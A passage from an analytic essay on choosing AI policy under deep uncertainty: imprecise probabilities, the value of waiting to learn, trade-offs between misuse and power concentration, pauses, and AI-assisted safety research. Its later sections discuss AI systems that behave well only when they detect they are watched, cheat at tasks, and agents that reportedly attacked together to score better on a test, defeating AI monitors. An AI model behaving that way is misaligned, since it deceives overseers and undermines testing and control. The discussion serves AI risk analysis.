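The compromise does better than restricting access in the right-hand column and worse in the left-hand one, so neither is clearly better. But the coin flip does better than the compromise in both columns. If that justifies preferring the coin flip, DiGiovanni's conclusion that no preference is ever justified is false. Thornley would rule out options like the compromise and choose one that is uniquely best under some set of probabilities.

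One judge called that "a very thin form of support", because such an option could be terrible under other probabilities. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable estimate, and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. Thornley's argument is a good objection to the claim that nothing can be compared, but it does not settle the hardest choice, between restricting and opening.

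Magnus Vinding argues that preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The project worth between −0.5 and +1.5 units has a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-width of 1. Doing nothing is worth exactly 0, so the project scores 0.5. A score above 1 would mean the project was better than doing nothing at every probability in the range.

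Degrees of preference avoid the odd result that one pessimistic estimate can turn a clear preference into no preference. But the score depends on where the range ends, and it would drop to 0 if the bottom were −1.5. *Results* reports a judge's concern that the ends are hopelessly fuzzy.

The other second-place essay, published under the name Impartial Partially, proposes setting aside effects we are clueless about and asking which individuals an action clearly helps or harms. The judges praised its reasoning, but two of them doubted that it would guide many decisions. Saving a child from malaria is good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we face the same difficulty when we try to weigh their interests.

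The argument from unawareness is strongest against people who want to maximise value over all of space and time. It is much weaker against calculations like Jones's, which mainly count people now alive, for whom extinction would plainly be bad. Anyone relying on such a calculation still needs to know whether a particular policy makes extinction less likely, but not how it affects distant galaxies.

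### Does uncertainty favour going ahead?

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued from radical uncertainty that we should go ahead with AI. He thought we can no more foresee the effects of AI than people in the 15th century could foresee those of the printing press, and he considered existential catastrophe one distant possibility among many. He also warned that people who speculate about an open future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destroying is easier than creating.

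The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to assume we were safe.

Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't make a danger small. Cowen's conclusion needs further support, and he offered some. For example, he argued that other countries such as China would develop AI anyway. That is a claim about the baseline, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how much we know about AI's effects.

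Uncertainty doesn't make a danger large either. Treating catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely gives a 50% risk, while treating the five outcomes in AI Impacts' survey as equally likely gives a 20% chance of the extremely bad one. As with the book's colour, the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, so any useful estimate has to rely on evidence about how AI systems behave and how people govern them.

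Uncertainty can, however, make information valuable. It gives people a reason to keep their options open if they can learn something that would change their choice before they make it.

### Waiting to learn

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 35% risk. The average risk is 20%, so launching now has an expected value of 0. If a period of study reveals which case is true, humanity can launch when alignment is easy, for a value of 75, and hold back when it is hard, for a value of 0. The average is 37.5, or 32.5 after subtracting 5 units for the study.

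An imperfect study is worth less. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, waiting is worth 17.5 units. If it reveals nothing, waiting loses 5 units.

Waiting helps because people can't undo a catastrophe and try again. If they could launch a dangerous system, notice the problem and undo the damage, they could learn by using it and would gain little from waiting.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may also cause a disaster. Some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. In the model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

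In this model, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it would bring faster growth. If the possible damage is proportional to the gain in productivity, faster growth increases both and puts more of the total value in the future. An early mistake could then destroy more value, so there is more reason to learn about the technology before committing to it.

But in their main model, people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how widely they have adopted the technology. That is doubtful for AI, because although researchers can study a system in confinement before release, some failures may appear only when millions of people use it or many systems interact. If people learn about the danger only through use, a complete halt delays that learning as well as the risk. Limited and reversible trials would then be better than either a full launch or a complete halt, provided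 that the trials can't cause a catastrophe.

### Reducing one risk while raising another

Some measures that make one AI disaster less likely make another more likely. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes a tension between controlling AI and distributing it. Fear of misuse leads people to restrict powerful models to governments and trusted companies, while fear of concentrated power leads them to want the same models spread widely.

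Barak thinks whether AI favors attackers or defenders depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, he expects it to help defenders more eventually, since it could give a small hospital a security team that works around the clock. Withholding AI from that hospital could leave it exposed. He is less sure who has the advantage with biological weapons. Blocking dangerous answers can delay misuse, but open models keep improving, so he wants governments to use the delay to detect new viruses earlier and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

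Barak worries most that a few people will control the most advanced AI systems. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and may be unable to check a government whose AI workers never resign or leak. He therefore wants the press, ordinary citizens and oversight bodies to have access to strong AI.

In the running example, suppose restricting access lowers the risk of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 0.6 points. If both outcomes are worth −400, the restriction is worth 5 − 3 = 2 units. If the dictatorship is instead worth −900, the restriction is worth 5 − 6 = −1.

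Barak accepts some restrictions but wants them to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks. Narrow rules would avoid giving a few organisations broad powers based on speculation. They work less well for a danger that becomes measurable only when it is too late to stop. Barak believes there should be warning signs before an AI takeover, and the case for narrow rules depends heavily on whether he is right. He also has ties to OpenAI, which would benefit from wide distribution, although he writes in a personal capacity.

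Barak guesses that if AI goes badly, the cause will be a combination of many factors rather than a single event. In that case, no one measure could remove most of the risk, and people would have to judge each measure by its effect on several dangers at once. Karnofsky similarly compares imperfect safeguards to a mosquito net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

### Buying time

AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026. The pauses are evidence that a company can stop work it considers too risky, even in a competitive industry, but not that stopping reduced the risk. To judge that, we would want to know what each company changed during its pause and whether failures became rarer in the same tests afterwards.

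Even if AI systems fail less often, they could be no safer. Barak notes that it will become harder to test whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals as the systems get better at recognising their situation. A system that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched would still pass the test.

Amodei's proposal to slow down and gain an extra year or two for alignment work is more ambitious. A slowdown is more politically plausible because the head of a leading company argues for it, but we can infer little from his support about how much risk the extra time would remove.

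As a rough illustration, suppose the delay loses 1 unit of benefits and a two-point change in the risk of catastrophe is worth 10 units. If the proposal has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by two points, a 20% chance of raising it by two points, and a 30% chance of having no effect, its expected value is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 units. If the chances of lowering and raising the risk were both 30%, the expected value would be −1 unit.

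The delay could do harm in several ways. Less careful companies could catch up, or developers could spend the time making their systems more powerful. A slowdown could also have the problems Bostrom lists for badly designed pauses, such as work moving underground. Barak's concern about power also applies, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect them from new competitors. Open membership, outside inspectors and a fixed end date would reduce that danger, though giving inspectors access to the most advanced systems would create more opportunities for theft.

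### Using AI to make AI safer

Extra time would allow more progress on safety if AI systems could do much of the research themselves, an approach Anthropic studied in 2026. *Success without dignity* suggests that AI could be especially useful for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because large numbers of AI systems could work through many small analyses.

The same systems could also speed up work on more powerful AI. If both kinds of research become ten times faster, safety researchers get no closer to catching up with developers, while governments have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. Karnofsky argues that safety research may not have to keep pace for long. One convincing demonstration of danger could persuade governments to act, and one cheap method of alignment that kept working as systems improved could solve much of the problem.

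AIs that do safety research would also have to be trustworthy. Barak thinks today's models have "bounded misalignment", meaning they may cheat at a task or misunderstand it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. A model with only this fault could monitor another, because the two would have no shared goal to conspire toward. Adding monitors would then raise the chance that at least one catches a failure.

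The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt this view. If the agents attacked to do better on their test, their misalignment was still bounded in Barak's sense. But they acted as a group, and a safety plan that relies on AI monitors fails if the monitors join in.

Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, since it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed the same. If each generation had 10% less misalignment than the one before, about 35% of the original amount would be left after ten generations. If each had 10% more, there would be 2.6 times as much. He is optimistic that enough effort and investment can make misalignment shrink, but he accepts that nobody has yet shown this. Developers could try to find out whether it is shrinking by measuring it in the same way across several generations before letting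 AI systems take over more of the research.
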